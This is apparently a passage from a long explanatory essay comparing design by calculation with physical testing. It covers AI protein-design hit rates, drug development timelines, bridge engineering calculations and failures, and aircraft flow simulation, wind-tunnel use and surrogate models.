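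General-purpose AI models can now do part of this work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, reports binding across five targets. GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes. Specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which designs to test, and the protein company Onava made and measured them. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) bound, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). This hit rate reflects the whole process, including the specialised models.

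Results differed widely between targets. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) lists 18 binders for the immune signalling protein IL-17A but only one for another target, TrkA. If OpenAI split the designs evenly between targets, that is about four tests per binder for IL-17A and 64 for TrkA. A team that had planned for the average of nine tests per binder would probably have found none for TrkA.

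OpenAI got much higher rates by starting from proteins that already worked. When its models redesigned the binding loops of six small antibodies, 128 of the 182 new sequences (70%) bound. This problem is easier because the rest of the antibody already has a suitable shape.

*Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab* (Vonk, 2026) describes a larger test that Anthropic ran in August 2026. Its Claude models chose, installed and ran existing protein-design programs. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, then made and measured the designs. Of the 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) bound, and Claude found binders for 14 of the 15 targets that gave usable measurements. The binding rate was higher than OpenAI's or RFdiffusion's, but the targets were different, so the results do not show which method is best.

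Designers also compare models by computed scores, which require no lab work. On one such test, 43.7% of designs from an internal OpenAI model succeeded, compared with 27.8% from RFdiffusion. OpenAI cautions in *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* that computed scores for protein models are "often of limited value", because a better score may not mean a more useful protein.

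### From a hit to a product

A hit rate is good evidence of how many candidates a laboratory must make to get one that passes a given test, but it doesn't cover later tests. For the OpenAI binders, those include whether the protein sticks to anything else, stays intact, has the desired effect in cells and is safe. If 11% of designs bind, half of the binders are stable enough and a third of those have the right effect, then under 2% of designs pass all three tests. The laboratory would need about 55 designs per success, compared with nine per binder.

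For materials, the later tests include cost, manufacture and durability. A compound that can be made as a gram of powder may be hard to make as a thin, even film, and a solar panel has to survive decades of sun and rain. Engineers speed up durability tests with extra heat and light, but they need evidence that the harsher conditions cause the same kind of damage as normal use.

Drug development shows how long these later stages can take. Insilico Medicine, a company that uses AI to design drugs, chose a protein called TNIK as a target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. It then used its software to design molecules to block the protein. The company says it took about 18 months to go from choosing the target to choosing a drug candidate, and that it made fewer than 80 molecules in that time. Those months included synthesis and tests in cells and animals as well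 as computing.

Insilico chose the candidate, now called rentosertib, in early 2021 and began a phase 1 safety trial about a year later. In June 2025, more than four years after choosing the molecule, it published the results of its first trial in patients. In that trial, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the group taking 60 milligrams once a day, and fell by 20 millilitres in the placebo group. Liver problems were among the most common reasons for stopping treatment. Each group had fewer than 20 patients, so the company still needed larger and longer trials to find out whether the drug works and is safe enough to approve.

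## Bridges designed by calculation and built once

Engineers usually calculate whether a bridge design will carry its load instead of testing a full-scale prototype. They then build the bridge once and open it to traffic. The calculation involves no quantum mechanics.

### Measured constants in place of atoms

A cubic metre of steel contains about 8 × 10²⁸ atoms, but a bridge designer needs only a few facts about how they behave together. The most important are stiffness and strength, which a technician measures by pulling a steel bar in a testing machine. Stiffness, written *E*, is the stress (force per unit area) divided by the fractional stretch, and for structural steel it is about 200 gigapascals. The yield strength is the stress at which the bar starts to deform permanently, about 250 megapascals (MPa) for a common grade.

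These two numbers include effects that would be very hard to compute. Steel yields when defects in its crystals move, and a perfect iron crystal would be tens of times stronger. A quantum calculation for the perfect crystal would therefore badly overestimate steel's strength, while the testing machine measures real steel with its defects. Steelmakers control their product closely enough that the same values hold in thousands of bridges.

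Consider a steel beam that rests on a support at each end. Its sag in the middle, δ, and its greatest stress, σ, are

δ = 5*wL*⁴ / 384*EI*

σ = *wL*²*c* / 8*I*

where *w* is the load per metre, *L* is the span, *c* is half the depth of the beam, and *I* depends on the shape of its cross-section. Suppose the beam is 10 metres long and 0.4 metres deep, with an *I* of 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ m⁴, and carries 10,000 newtons per metre (about a tonne), including its own weight. Then

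δ = 5 × 10,000 × 10⁴ / (384 × 200 × 10⁹ × 2.3 × 10⁻⁴) ≈ 0.028 m

σ = 10,000 × 10² × 0.2 / (8 × 2.3 × 10⁻⁴) ≈ 109 MPa

Both results are proportional to the load, so an engineer can calculate the effects of traffic, snow and the bridge's own weight separately and add them up. Errors also stay in proportion, so a 5% error in the stiffness makes the sag wrong by about 5%, whereas a small error in a reaction barrier can change the predicted rate by a factor of several.

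These linear equations hold only while the deflections are small and the steel returns to its original shape when the load is removed. Long suspension bridges deflect enough to need nonlinear equations, which take more computing but still don't require modeling atoms.

### Safety factors

A safety factor is the ratio between the stress that would cause failure and the stress the engineer expects. The beam yields at 250 MPa and the expected stress is 109 MPa, so its safety factor is 2.3. If the design rules require at least 1.67, the beam passes. If the load turns out to be 20% heavier and the steel 10% weaker than expected, the stress is about 130 MPa and the strength is 225 MPa, so the ratio is still 1.7.

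This is why bridge designers don't need anything close to the 1% accuracy that titotal wanted for band gaps. Nobody knows the weight of the worst future traffic jam to within 1% anyway. The margin requires extra steel, which is acceptable in most bridges but often too heavy for a structure that has to fly or float.

### The finite element method

Simple formulas exist only for simple shapes. For something like the joint where several members of a bridge meet, engineers use the finite element method, which works as follows:

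1. The engineer divides the structure into small pieces, such as triangles or bricks, that share corner points called nodes. Together the pieces form a mesh.
2. Within each piece, the program assumes that movement varies in a simple way from node to node, often in a straight line.
3. Using the measured stiffness of the material, the program calculates the forces at the nodes that any given movement would produce.
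4. It adds up the forces from all the pieces and requires them to balance the load at every node. This gives a set of linear equations, *Ku* = *F*, where *F* lists the loads, *u* lists the unknown movements and *K* contains the stiffnesses.
5. It holds the supports still, solves for *u*, and calculates the stress in each piece from how much the piece has distorted.

For example, divide a rod hanging from a ceiling into two equal pieces of stiffness *k*, and pull the bottom with a force *F*. If the middle node moves by *u*₁ and the bottom one by *u*₂, the forces balance when

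2*ku*₁ − *ku*₂ = 0

−*ku*₁ + *ku*₂ = *F*

The solution is *u*₁ = *F*/*k* and *u*₂ = 2*F*/*k*. A model of a large structure has the same form, with up to millions of equations.

The finite element method grew out of aircraft design. *Eighty Years of the Finite Element Method* (Liu, Li and Park, 2021) traces its mathematical roots to 1941 and its practical form to Boeing, where the civil engineer Ray Clough spent the summer of 1952 trying to analyse a delta wing. Clough, Jon Turner and two colleagues published the landmark paper in 1956, and Clough named the method in 1960. At first his university's only suitable computer could solve at most 40 equations, enough for about 20 nodes in a flat sheet. The stresses he presented in 1960 were inaccurate because the mesh was coarse, and most of the audience was unimpressed.

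Two years later, Clough used a better computer to analyse the Norfork Dam in Arkansas, which had cracked during construction in 1942. According to Liu and colleagues, a mesh of about 200 triangles gave the right position and size for the crack, which temperature changes had caused. The crack was already known, so the match is weaker evidence than a correct forecast would have been, but the analysis needed very little computing.

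The amount of computation grows polynomially with the number of nodes. Each new node in a solid adds three unknowns, one for each direction of movement, whereas each new electron multiplies the number of entries in the joint quantum state. Halving the width of every piece gives about eight times as many nodes and, with the simplest kind of piece, roughly halves the error in the stress. The solving time rises by a factor of about eight with the best iterative methods and about 64 with a standard direct method.

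Engineers avoid most of this work by using small pieces only where the stress changes sharply. They have to either know where those places are or refine the mesh in stages until the answer stops changing.

### Effects missing from the model

A few famous bridge failures show which errors a safety factor doesn't cover. We can't use them to estimate how often calculation goes wrong, because failures are rare among the hundreds of thousands of bridges in use.

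The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State collapsed in November 1940, four months after it opened, in a wind of about 68 kilometres per hour. Its designers had treated wind as a steady sideways push, and the bridge could have withstood a much stronger push of that kind. A federal board of inquiry concluded in 1941 that it was strong enough for all the static forces designers usually considered. But the deck was exceptionally flexible, and when it twisted, the changed air flow around it made it twist further.

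Vibrations normally die away because friction removes energy from them, an effect called damping. At Tacoma Narrows the wind added energy faster than friction removed it, so the total damping was negative and the twisting grew. Making the deck twice as strong, but no stiffer, would probably just have delayed the collapse.

London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge, had a similar problem, caused by walkers instead of wind. It swayed sideways so much on its opening day in June 2000 that it had to close. Walkers push sideways with only about a tenth of the force they exert downwards, and designers had assumed that a crowd's sideways pushes would largely cancel out.

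*Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation* (Belykh, Bocian and colleagues, 2021) disputes the best-known explanation for the swaying, which is that walkers fell into step with the bridge and with one another, so their pushes added up. The paper reports little evidence of synchronized footsteps on any of the roughly 30 bridges known to have swayed under crowds. The most definitive study estimated that only 20% of the crowd walked in time with the bridge. Four days after the Millennium Bridge opened, the physicist Brian Josephson wrote that the problem had "little to do with crowds walking in step" and came from people trying to keep their balance.

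To see how this could work, imagine two people whose steps are mirror images, so that one pushes left as hard as the other pushes right. If the deck moves left during the step, the angle of one person's leg to the vertical increases and the other's decreases. Their sideways pushes no longer cancel, and the difference acts in the direction the deck is already moving. On average, each walker therefore adds a little negative damping. With *N* walkers, the total damping is

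*c* = *c*₀ + *Nσ*

where *c*₀ is the damping of the empty bridge and *σ*, which is usually negative, is the average contribution of one walker. The sway starts to grow when *N* exceeds −*c*₀/*σ*. Belykh and colleagues used a *c*₀ of 29,251 newton-seconds per metre. If each walker contributed −200, the bridge would become unstable with the 147th person.

In simulations of three crowds, with people added one at a time, the bridge became unstable even when the walkers could not change the timing of their steps. When the walkers had a strong tendency to synchronize, they did so only after the sway had started. An earlier study with the same model of walkers had supported synchronization as the explanation, but it had used crowds of fixed size. The engineers who repaired the bridge had also measured negative damping from each walker, and the extra dampers they installed fixed the problem.

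This evidence favours negative damping, although the older explanation, synchronization, still appears in papers such as *A Review on Comfort of Pedestrian Bridges Under Human-Induced Vibrations*. The choice between them affects design. If synchronization were the cause, a bridge that sways only 0.4 times a second would be safe, because people would have to walk at well under half their normal pace to match it. Belykh and colleagues say such a bridge may still be at risk. Detailed reports of crowds causing sideways sway go back to 1972, but designers still did not normally account for the effect in 2000.

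### Errors in the calculation

Sleipner A was a gas and oil platform for the North Sea. Its 110-metre-high concrete base sank in a Norwegian fjord in August 1991 while engineers were lowering it in the water to prepare for attaching the deck. The base was a cluster of 24 hollow cells with small triangular gaps between them that filled with water, and the wall of one gap gave way.

The designers of the Sleipner platform had divided its structure into 23,000 finite elements. Statoil, the platform's owner, found that the computed shear forces (forces that make one part of a wall slide past the next) near the failure were only 53% of the correct values, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *STATOIL CITES DESIGN ERRORS IN SLEIPNER STRUCTURE LOSS* (1991). The mesh there was too crude to give the right stresses, and NAFEMS (2016), an association for engineering simulation, describes the modelling of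 that area as inadequate.

A true force 1.9 times the computed one would by itself use up a safety factor of 1.5. But the designers had also overestimated the strength of the wall. Collins, Vecchio and colleagues (2000), in *FAILURE OF AN OFFSHORE PLATFORM*, whom the design firm hired to study the failure, compared the depths of water that the wall could withstand:

| | Depth of water (metres) |
| --- | --- |
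| Depth the wall had to withstand safely | 70 |
| Depth required for a safety factor of 1.5 | 105 |
| Failure depth according to the concrete design code | 120 |
| Actual failure depth | about 65 |
| Failure depth in the new finite element analysis | 62 |

The new analysis came within 5% of the real failure depth on its first run. It used a model of reinforced concrete that researchers at the University of Toronto had developed from many laboratory experiments. Finite element analysis could therefore predict the failure if engineers used a suitable model of the material and examined the right part of the structure.

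A hand calculation could also have exposed the error in the forces. The shear at the two ends of a wall has to balance the water pressure on it, so each end carries about half the total force. Collins and colleagues recommend such checks for every complex structure. Because lost gas production was costing perhaps $1 million a day, the company didn't wait for corrected software. Engineers designed the replacement by hand, using methods from 20 years earlier, and it was ready for its deck 20 months after the sinking.

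A footbridge under construction at Florida International University collapsed in March 2018 because of errors that its designers could have found with very little computing. The 53-metre span fell onto a road and killed six people. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street, Miami, Florida*, attributes the collapse to the designer's errors in calculating both the load on one joint and the joint's strength. The load was almost double the calculated figure, according to the trade publication Construction Dive. The designers had more than one computer model of the bridge, and the trade publication ENR reports that they took the forces from the one they thought would represent the joint better.

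An outside firm reviewed the design and missed the errors. The state transport department also reviewed it but did not check any calculations. In the days before the collapse, workers documented cracks more than 40 times wider than engineers generally accept in reinforced concrete. The designers trusted their calculation even though the measured cracks contradicted it. The NTSB lists several messages in which they said the cracks were not a safety concern, the last on the morning of the collapse.

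More computing power would have helped directly only with the Sleipner mesh. For the Florida bridge, a competent independent check would have been enough. An AI system that repeated every calculation by a different method might prevent many errors like these two, but it would be less reliable at finding an effect that nobody had put into the equations.

### What engineers still test

Since the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed, designers of long bridges have tested models in wind tunnels, because computing the turbulent flow around a moving deck is difficult. *Third Bosporus Bridge Aerodynamics* (Zasso, Belloli and colleagues) states that wind-tunnel tests must validate the numerical studies before a project gets final approval.

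Most of these tests need only a short section of the deck. Politecnico di Milano's *Wind safety for the new Genoa bridge* describes tests on a 1:40 scale section. Engineers measured the steady force of the wind, the effect of eddies shed by the deck, and the conditions in which the deck would start to flutter, as the Tacoma Narrows deck did. They then put the measurements into a simulation of the whole bridge. Like the measured stiffness of steel, these few numbers replace physics that would take too much computing.

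The proposed bridge over the Strait of Messina, between Sicily and mainland Italy, shows how much testing an unprecedented design can need. Its main span would be 3,300 metres, about 60% longer than the 2,023 metres of Turkey's 1915 Çanakkale Bridge, which set the world record when it opened in 2022. In 2010 the Danish laboratory FORCE Technology tested seven versions of the deck in a wind tunnel at 1:80 scale, picked the best and tested it further.

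In August 2026 Italy's public works council approved further design work on the bridge, subject to more than 100 requirements and recommendations, according to Il Post's *Quindi a che punto siamo col ponte sullo Stretto?* (2026). Four laboratories had tested the deck, and some of their results differed. The council objected that the designers had not always used the more cautious value. It also wanted new wind-tunnel tests on the cables, which might gallop (swing in large, growing movements), and new geological surveys to find which faults are active.

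The council also asked for further tests on a flexible model of the complete bridge. Briotti (2026), in *Ponte sullo Stretto di Messina, Consiglio del Lavori Pubblici frena*, reports that the council wants the largest possible scale and suggests looking at bigger wind tunnels outside Europe. The scale matters because air flows differently around small objects. Calabrò (2026), in *Ponte sullo Stretto di Messina, Palamara spiega i test*, describes a model whose main span is 13.2 metres long. At that scale, 1:250, the 60-metre-wide deck is only 24 centimetres across.

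Testing doesn't explain most of the project's delay. FORCE Technology ran its 2010 section tests within one month, while the council's previous opinion on the bridge dates from 1997. According to Il Post, the project still needs a new funding decision and another review by the state auditors, who blocked it in 2025.

Engineers also test finished bridges, often by parking loaded trucks on them and comparing the measured sag with the calculated sag. If the structure responds linearly, they can learn its stiffness without loading it anywhere near failure. Before the Millennium Bridge reopened, engineers added walkers in stages to check its response to a crowd. Such tests can reveal a design error only after someone has paid to build the bridge.

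### How far the success carries over

Bridge designers can do without prototypes partly because they rely on many earlier experiments, including material tests, wind-tunnel measurements and the behaviour of older bridges. Designing by calculation should therefore also work well for new arrangements of familiar materials, such as an unusual building or machine part, if they fail in familiar ways.

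Engineers can't measure a new material's constants until someone makes a sample. The number of experiments depends mainly on how many materials engineers use, not on how many designs they consider. If 50 tests are enough to characterize an alloy and engineers use it in 1,000 designs, they need one test for every 20 designs. Stiffness takes minutes to measure, but some constants take much longer. To measure how slowly a metal stretches under load at high temperature, engineers may test samples for 10,000 hours, or almost 14 months, no matter how quickly they can design parts.

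Safety factors also work poorly when the designer has to hit a narrow target, because extra material can't make up for an inaccurate calculation. A beam that is stronger than necessary is still a good beam, so its designer can err on the side of strength. But for a green LED, a band gap that is too large is as bad as one that is too small, and a higher dose of a drug may work better but also do more harm.

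Unknown ways of failing are a bigger problem. Bridge builders had centuries of experience and still missed the effects that shook Tacoma Narrows and the Millennium Bridge. Designers of a new kind of battery or implant have much less experience, so they have more reason to test complete devices under realistic conditions. Such tests are often much easier for them than for bridge builders, because a battery cell costs far less to build and break than a bridge.

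## What flow simulation took over from the wind tunnel

Since about 1980, aircraft designers have moved much of the work of shaping a wing from the wind tunnel to the computer, even though air flow determines how much weight an aircraft can lift and how much fuel it burns. Bridge designers, who depend on air flow far less, still measure wind forces in tunnels because simulating turbulent air takes so much computing.

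Computational fluid dynamics (CFD) means solving the equations of flow numerically. At low speeds, where the density of air ρ hardly changes, the main one is the Navier-Stokes equation:

ρ(∂u/∂t + u·∇u) = −∇p + μ∇²u

Here u is the velocity, p is the pressure and μ is the viscosity, or internal friction, of the air. The equation is Newton's second law for a small parcel of air. The left side is mass times acceleration, and the right side is the sum of the forces from pressure differences and friction, both per unit volume.

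A program divides the air around the aircraft into a grid and stores a few numbers at each point, such as the pressure and the three components of velocity. Doubling the volume of air doubles how many numbers the program stores, whereas each added electron multiplies the size of the joint quantum state.

### The range of eddy sizes

Turbulent flow takes a lot of computation to simulate. The flow carries its own motion along, as described by the term u·∇u, and this breaks large eddies into smaller ones. These break up in turn, until friction turns the motion of the smallest eddies into heat. An exact simulation needs a grid fine enough to resolve the smallest eddies and large enough to cover the whole wing.

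The Reynolds number indicates how wide this range is:

Re = UL/ν

where U is the speed, L is the length of the wing from front to back and ν is the viscosity divided by the density. If each kilogram of air turns energy of motion into heat at a rate ε, the smallest eddies have a size of about

η = (ν³/ε)^(1/4)

The largest eddies supply this energy at a rate of roughly U³/L. Putting that in place of ε gives L/η ≈ Re^(3/4), which is the number of grid points needed in each direction. Air should also cross no more than about one grid cell per time step, so the number of steps grows at the same rate:

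grid points ∝ Re^(3/4) × Re^(3/4) × Re^(3/4) = Re^(9/4)

total computation ∝ Re^(9/4) × Re^(3/4) = Re³

Doubling the Reynolds number therefore takes eight times as much computing, which *Influence of the spatial resolution on fine-scale features in DNS of turbulence* (2014) describes as nearly an order of magnitude. *Validation and Minimizing CFD Uncertainty for Commercial Aircraft Applications* (2009), by the Boeing engineer Tinoco, compares an aircraft at a Reynolds number of 3 million, typical of an ordinary wind tunnel, with the same aircraft at 40 million. By the same scaling, simulating the aircraft at 40 million takes about 2,400 times as much computing as at 3 million. In the quantum case, a full list of configurations grows by that factor with only five or six more electrons and orbitals.

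On a wing, most of the small eddies are in the boundary layer, the thin layer of air that the surface slows down. Yang and Griffin (2020), in *Grid-point and time-step requirements for direct numerical simulation and large-eddy simulation*, estimated how many grid points and time steps each method needs for a boundary layer on a flat plate. Direct numerical simulation (DNS) resolves every eddy. Large-eddy simulation (LES) resolves only the large ones and uses a formula for the effect of the rest. The eddies closest to the surface are so small that even LES needs a very fine grid there. Wall-modelled LES avoids this by using a formula for the effect of those eddies too.

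| Method | Grid points grow as | Computation grows as | Grid points at Re = 50 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DNS | Re^2.05 | Re^2.91 | 250 billion |
| LES, resolved down to the surface | Re^1.86 | Re^2.72 | 6 billion |
| Wall-modelled LES | Re^1.00 | Re^1.14 | 140 million |

The last column follows from their formulas for a plate four times as long as it is wide. With wall-modelled LES, raising the Reynolds number from 3 million to 40 million increases the computing needed by a factor of only about 19.

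Earlier estimates of the exponent for grid points are almost the same for LES resolved down to the surface, at 1.8 and 1.86. For DNS, a 2012 estimate was higher, at 2.64, because it kept the finest spacing at every height above the surface. Yang and Griffin let the spacing grow with height because eddies are larger farther from the surface. OLCF's *Boeing uses Jaguar to validate aircraft modeling applications* (2011), from the supercomputing centre at Oak Ridge, reports that accurately resolving flow that has separated from the aircraft would take about 10²¹ points on a fixed grid, but 10⁷ or 10⁸ on one that adapts to the flow.

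In *Effectiveness of CFD for Aircraft Design*, Raj (2024) does not expect DNS of an airliner's wing to be feasible until around 2080. That date comes from a 2012 presentation and assumes that computing power will keep growing at its historical rate. The estimate may be too pessimistic. In 2024, according to Aerospace America, teams from NASA and GE Aerospace used the Frontier supercomputer to run simulations with hundreds of billions of grid points, about as many as the plate needs. But even if one DNS calculation of a wing were possible, the method would be impractical for routine design, because a designer has to examine many shapes in many flight conditions.

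Exact simulation can therefore be out of reach without exponential growth, so aircraft designers rely on approximations, as chemists do.

### Averaging the eddies away

The standard method in aircraft design computes no individual eddies. It splits the velocity at each point into an average and a fluctuation, then averages the equations. Fluctuations cancel out on their own, but a product of two fluctuations does not cancel if they tend to rise and fall together. The averaged equations therefore contain extra terms such as

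−ρ⟨u′v′⟩

where u′ and v′ are fluctuations in two directions and the brackets mean an average. These terms act like additional friction. The averaged equations do not determine them, so the engineer has to add a turbulence model, which estimates them from the average flow. The combination is called RANS, for Reynolds-averaged Navier-Stokes.

The turbulence model has much the same role as the functional in DFT, and more computing power does not correct its errors either.

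Engineers used even simpler methods before computers could handle RANS for a whole aircraft. In the 1960s they began using panel methods, which leave out friction and divide only the aircraft's surface into pieces. According to Raj, these give good estimates of lift as long as the air follows the surface smoothly, and the simplest ones run in seconds or minutes on a modern workstation. Methods from the 1970s could also model the shock waves that form on a wing near the speed of sound. In the 1980s engineers began solving the full equations for frictionless flow, and RANS became routine in the 1990s.

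Raj also describes a comparison between DNS and a form of LES on a small wing at a Reynolds number of only 60,000. The two methods generally agreed on where the flow left the surface and where it became turbulent, but DNS took 25 times as much processor time.

### Fewer wings in the tunnel

Boeing's engineers ran an estimated 100 to 200 flow simulations in 1973 and more than 20,000 in 2002. Boeing told a US Senate committee that the number of wings it tested in wind tunnels fell from 77 for the 767 in 1980 to 11 for the 787 about 25 years later. Tinoco's slides and those of his colleague Ball (2008), in *Contributions of CFD to the 787*, also give counts of 38, 18 and 11 for the designs in between, which included the 737-300, the 777 and the 737 Next Generation.

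The number of wing designs Boeing used to test is uncertain. In a 2004 press release about the 7E7, the original name of the 787, Boeing said it had tested "as many as 60" in the past and would now need fewer than a dozen. Aviation Week's *Boeing Maps Out Wind-Tunnel Testing for 7E7* gives 50 to 60 for the 767. The drop to 11 is large on any of these figures, ranging from 78% if the earlier number was 50 to 86% if it was 77.

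Tinoco writes that "desperation" drove the use of CFD at Boeing; saving tests was not the main reason. In the 1980s, engineers could not reach their drag targets by trying one wing after another, so they turned to inverse design, in which they choose the pressures they want on the wing and the computer finds a shape that produces them. They used this on the 777 and the 737 Next Generation. When inverse design fell short on a four-engine aircraft in the 1990s, they had the computer search for the shape with the least drag, as they later did for the 787. Tinoco mentions pressure to shorten development only after these design problems. That pressure led Boeing to use CFD for structural loads and for stability and control.

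Engineers also used CFD to find wing designs that trial and error had not, so counting only the tests it avoided understates its contribution. Tinoco lists dozens of other uses on the 787, from icing to cabin noise.

To choose between two shapes, Boeing's engineers needed to predict the difference in drag between them, not the exact drag of each. Tinoco shows results from several programs that each missed the measured drag by a roughly constant amount. After adding one fixed correction per program, the engineers could predict that difference. Quantum chemists rely on the same kind of error cancellation when they rank similar catalysts.

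In a blind test in the 2000s, participants in an international workshop on drag prediction calculated how much adding a small fairing where the wing joins the body would change an aircraft's drag. Their answers varied widely, although they considered their programs validated. In June 2006, the organisers presented a narrower set of answers, which excluded calculations with odd pressures or an implausibly large region of separated flow. NASA tested the shapes in October 2007, and the measurements confirmed the narrower prediction. An engineer with one of the rejected calculations and no others to compare it with might have trusted it.

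### The testing that remained

The number of wings tested fell much more than the amount of testing. According to Tinoco, tunnel tests for developing an aircraft's outer shape fell by 50%, so each remaining wing probably spent longer in the tunnel. Boeing said in a press release that it expected the 787 to require more than 15,000 hours of tunnel time, the equivalent of one tunnel running day and night for 20 months. Even in a presentation on CFD's contributions to the 787, Ball describes the aircraft's tunnel programme as extensive.

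Military aircraft have needed more tunnel testing than airliners. Raj reports over 40,000 hours of tunnel tests for the F-22 fighter and over 48,000 for the F-35, although designers used CFD on both. These totals show that CFD had not replaced the tunnel as the main source of data. It may still have reduced the testing needed, since fighters fly at steeper angles and make sharper manoeuvres than airliners.

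Wind tunnel measurements also need correction. The walls and supports disturb the air, the model bends, and its Reynolds number is usually lower than in flight. Boeing uses CFD to calculate corrections for the difference in Reynolds number. In flight tests, engineers cannot measure the total aerodynamic force on an aircraft directly, so they infer it from how the aircraft flies and how much fuel it burns.

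Tinoco describes how a CFD team spent nearly a year trying to match a measured shock wave on a wing. The shock's position in their chosen condition was extremely sensitive to the exact speed and angle, and it varied between repeated tunnel tests, so better equations would not have fixed the mismatch. Tinoco concludes that engineers should compare trends over many conditions and validate the whole process, including the grid and the people who run it, instead of the program alone.

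### Take-off, landing and stall

At cruise, air follows the surface of an airliner's wing closely, and RANS works well. For take-off and landing, pilots extend slats at the front of the wing and flaps at the back to produce enough lift at low speed. As the wing tilts up, it produces more lift until the air separates from its upper surface. Beyond that angle, lift falls and the aircraft stalls. Separation creates large, unsteady eddies that vary with the wing's shape, and a turbulence model fitted to smoother flows may describe them badly.

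Raj gives the example of a model of a tailless combat aircraft. Above an angle of attack of 15 degrees, different turbulence models in the same program gave different values for the lift, and none matched the tunnel data. The computed pitching moment, the tendency of the nose to rise or fall, was wrong at all angles tested. In another case, the shaking forces that engineers computed for the F-22's tail fins were far too low. A finer grid around the fins' rounded front edges corrected them, but the engineers knew of the error only because they had tunnel data.

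NASA has set a target of predicting an airliner's maximum lift to within 5%, mainly using wall-modelled LES. To see what that accuracy is worth, write the lift as

lift = ½ρV²SC

where V is the speed, S is the area of the wing and C is the lift coefficient, which depends on the wing's shape and angle. At the lowest possible flying speed, C is at its maximum and the lift just equals the weight. If the true maximum is 5% below the prediction, an aircraft that should be able to land at 200 tonnes can carry only 190 tonnes at the same speed. The difference is roughly 100 passengers with luggage. Alternatively, it can keep its weight and fly about 2.6% faster, which means a longer runway.

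Researchers test their simulation methods in a series of High Lift Prediction Workshops, using a standard airliner shape that laboratories have measured in wind tunnels. At the fifth workshop, in August 2024, methods that resolve the large eddies improved predictions of maximum lift more consistently than other methods. These eddy-resolving simulations needed about a billion unknowns. Aerospace America reports that the simulations still did not properly capture how the air on the slats becomes turbulent or how air separates from the flaps at low angles.

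In May 2025 NASA held a workshop to assess progress towards the 5% target. *The State of Scale-Resolving Simulations for Aircraft High-Lift Applications* (Coleman, Malik and colleagues, 2025) summarises the discussion. Participants agreed that wall-modelled LES had become substantially better at predicting maximum lift. But at low angles of attack, where lift rises steadily and the problem ought to be easier, it was often worse than RANS. Setting up the grids also still required experts.

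The most important gap they list is that nobody had shown wall-modelled LES could predict the maximum lift of a realistic aircraft that researchers had not already used for validation. Groups around the world had worked together on the same shape for years, which sped up progress but meant their results were not truly blind. Good agreement on that shape is therefore weaker evidence about a new design than it appears.

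These simulations also still take a lot of computing time. For *HiLiftAeroML* (2026), Ashton, Clark and colleagues, including engineers from Nvidia and Boeing, ran 1,800 of them on versions of the standard airliner with different slat and flap settings. Each used a grid of 300 to 500 million cells and took an average of 432 hours of graphics-processor time. The results for one landing configuration agreed well with tunnel measurements of lift, drag and pitching moment at three angles. Adapting the grid to the flow had made the predictions of drag and pitching moment much more accurate.

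### Certification by analysis

Before a new aircraft can carry passengers, its manufacturer has to show regulators that it meets safety rules, many of which concern take-off and landing. *Using Exascale Computing for New Insights into High-Lift Ground Testing*, from Argonne's supercomputing centre (ALCF), puts the cost of the ground and flight tests at nearly $1 billion per design. In certification by analysis, regulators may accept computed results instead of tests if the manufacturer can show that the results are reliable.

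Certification requires much more from simulation than design does. A designer comparing two wings can use a simulation that has the same error for both, but a regulator needs the correct value for the real aircraft, in conditions that include engine failure, ice and sideways flight. In slides from 2008, Ball contrasted "certification by demonstration" today with "certification by simulation" tomorrow, and asked when tomorrow would come. Seventeen years later, some participants in NASA's workshop thought certification by simulation was still very far off, because flight tests continued to produce aerodynamic surprises. Coleman and colleagues say that methods that resolve eddies cannot yet be the basis for certification or general design tools, though they have answered specific questions about problems in flight.

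Progress since then has come partly from hardware. Aerospace America's review of 2025 describes a NASA simulation of the standard airliner near maximum lift at a Reynolds number of 30 million, close to full scale. It also reports that NASA can now build an adapted grid automatically from a solid model of the aircraft, so a user with little experience can run a detailed simulation. The blind tests are still missing, but automatic gridding reduces expert labour, which could matter as much as computing time for a company that wants to try many designs.

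### Surrogates for flow

A surrogate model predicts the forces on a new shape without solving the flow equations for it. Researchers run a conventional solver on many shapes, then train a neural network to reproduce the results. The network takes the shape, its speed and its angle to the airflow as input, and returns the pressure and friction at each point on the surface. Adding these up gives the lift and drag.

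Papers on such models often report enormous speedups, but many of the comparisons are unfair. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard method on equations related to fluid flow. In 60 of them (79%), the baseline was weak. Some papers compared an approximate network with a much more accurate solver, which would also have been faster on a coarser grid. For a three-dimensional flow that changes over time, a grid four times coarser in each direction also allows time steps four times as long, which cuts the solver's work by a factor of about 4⁴, or 256. Other papers used a solver that was slow for the problem.

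McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard method did better in seven. Most of these involved simple problems in one or two dimensions, for which very efficient solvers exist, so the result may not hold for a complete aircraft. They also suspect that researchers rarely publish failures, since only four of the 82 papers they found reported that a network had done worse.

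Even a fair speedup figure leaves out the time spent generating training data. *No Free Lunch in Flow Surrogates under Time-Varying Boundary Conditions* (2026) reports this time for two problems, a film and a wake. For the film, a trained network was about 44,000 times faster than the solver, but preparing it took 789 hours, nearly all of it spent running the solver. The network saved time overall only after about 70 uses. For the wake, the network was more than 4,000 times faster and saved time only after about 646 uses. Over 1,000 uses, with preparation included, the network would be about 14 times faster than the solver for the film and only 1.5 times faster for the wake. The solver ran on CPUs and the network on a GPU, so part of the speedup may come from the hardware.

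Surrogates can be very accurate for shapes similar to those in their training data. In *Ground-Wing* (2026), the best of six networks had average errors of 0.85% in lift and 0.89% in drag for wings close to the ground. These errors are measured against RANS, so they don't include any error in the turbulence model. The networks were less accurate outside the range of their training data.

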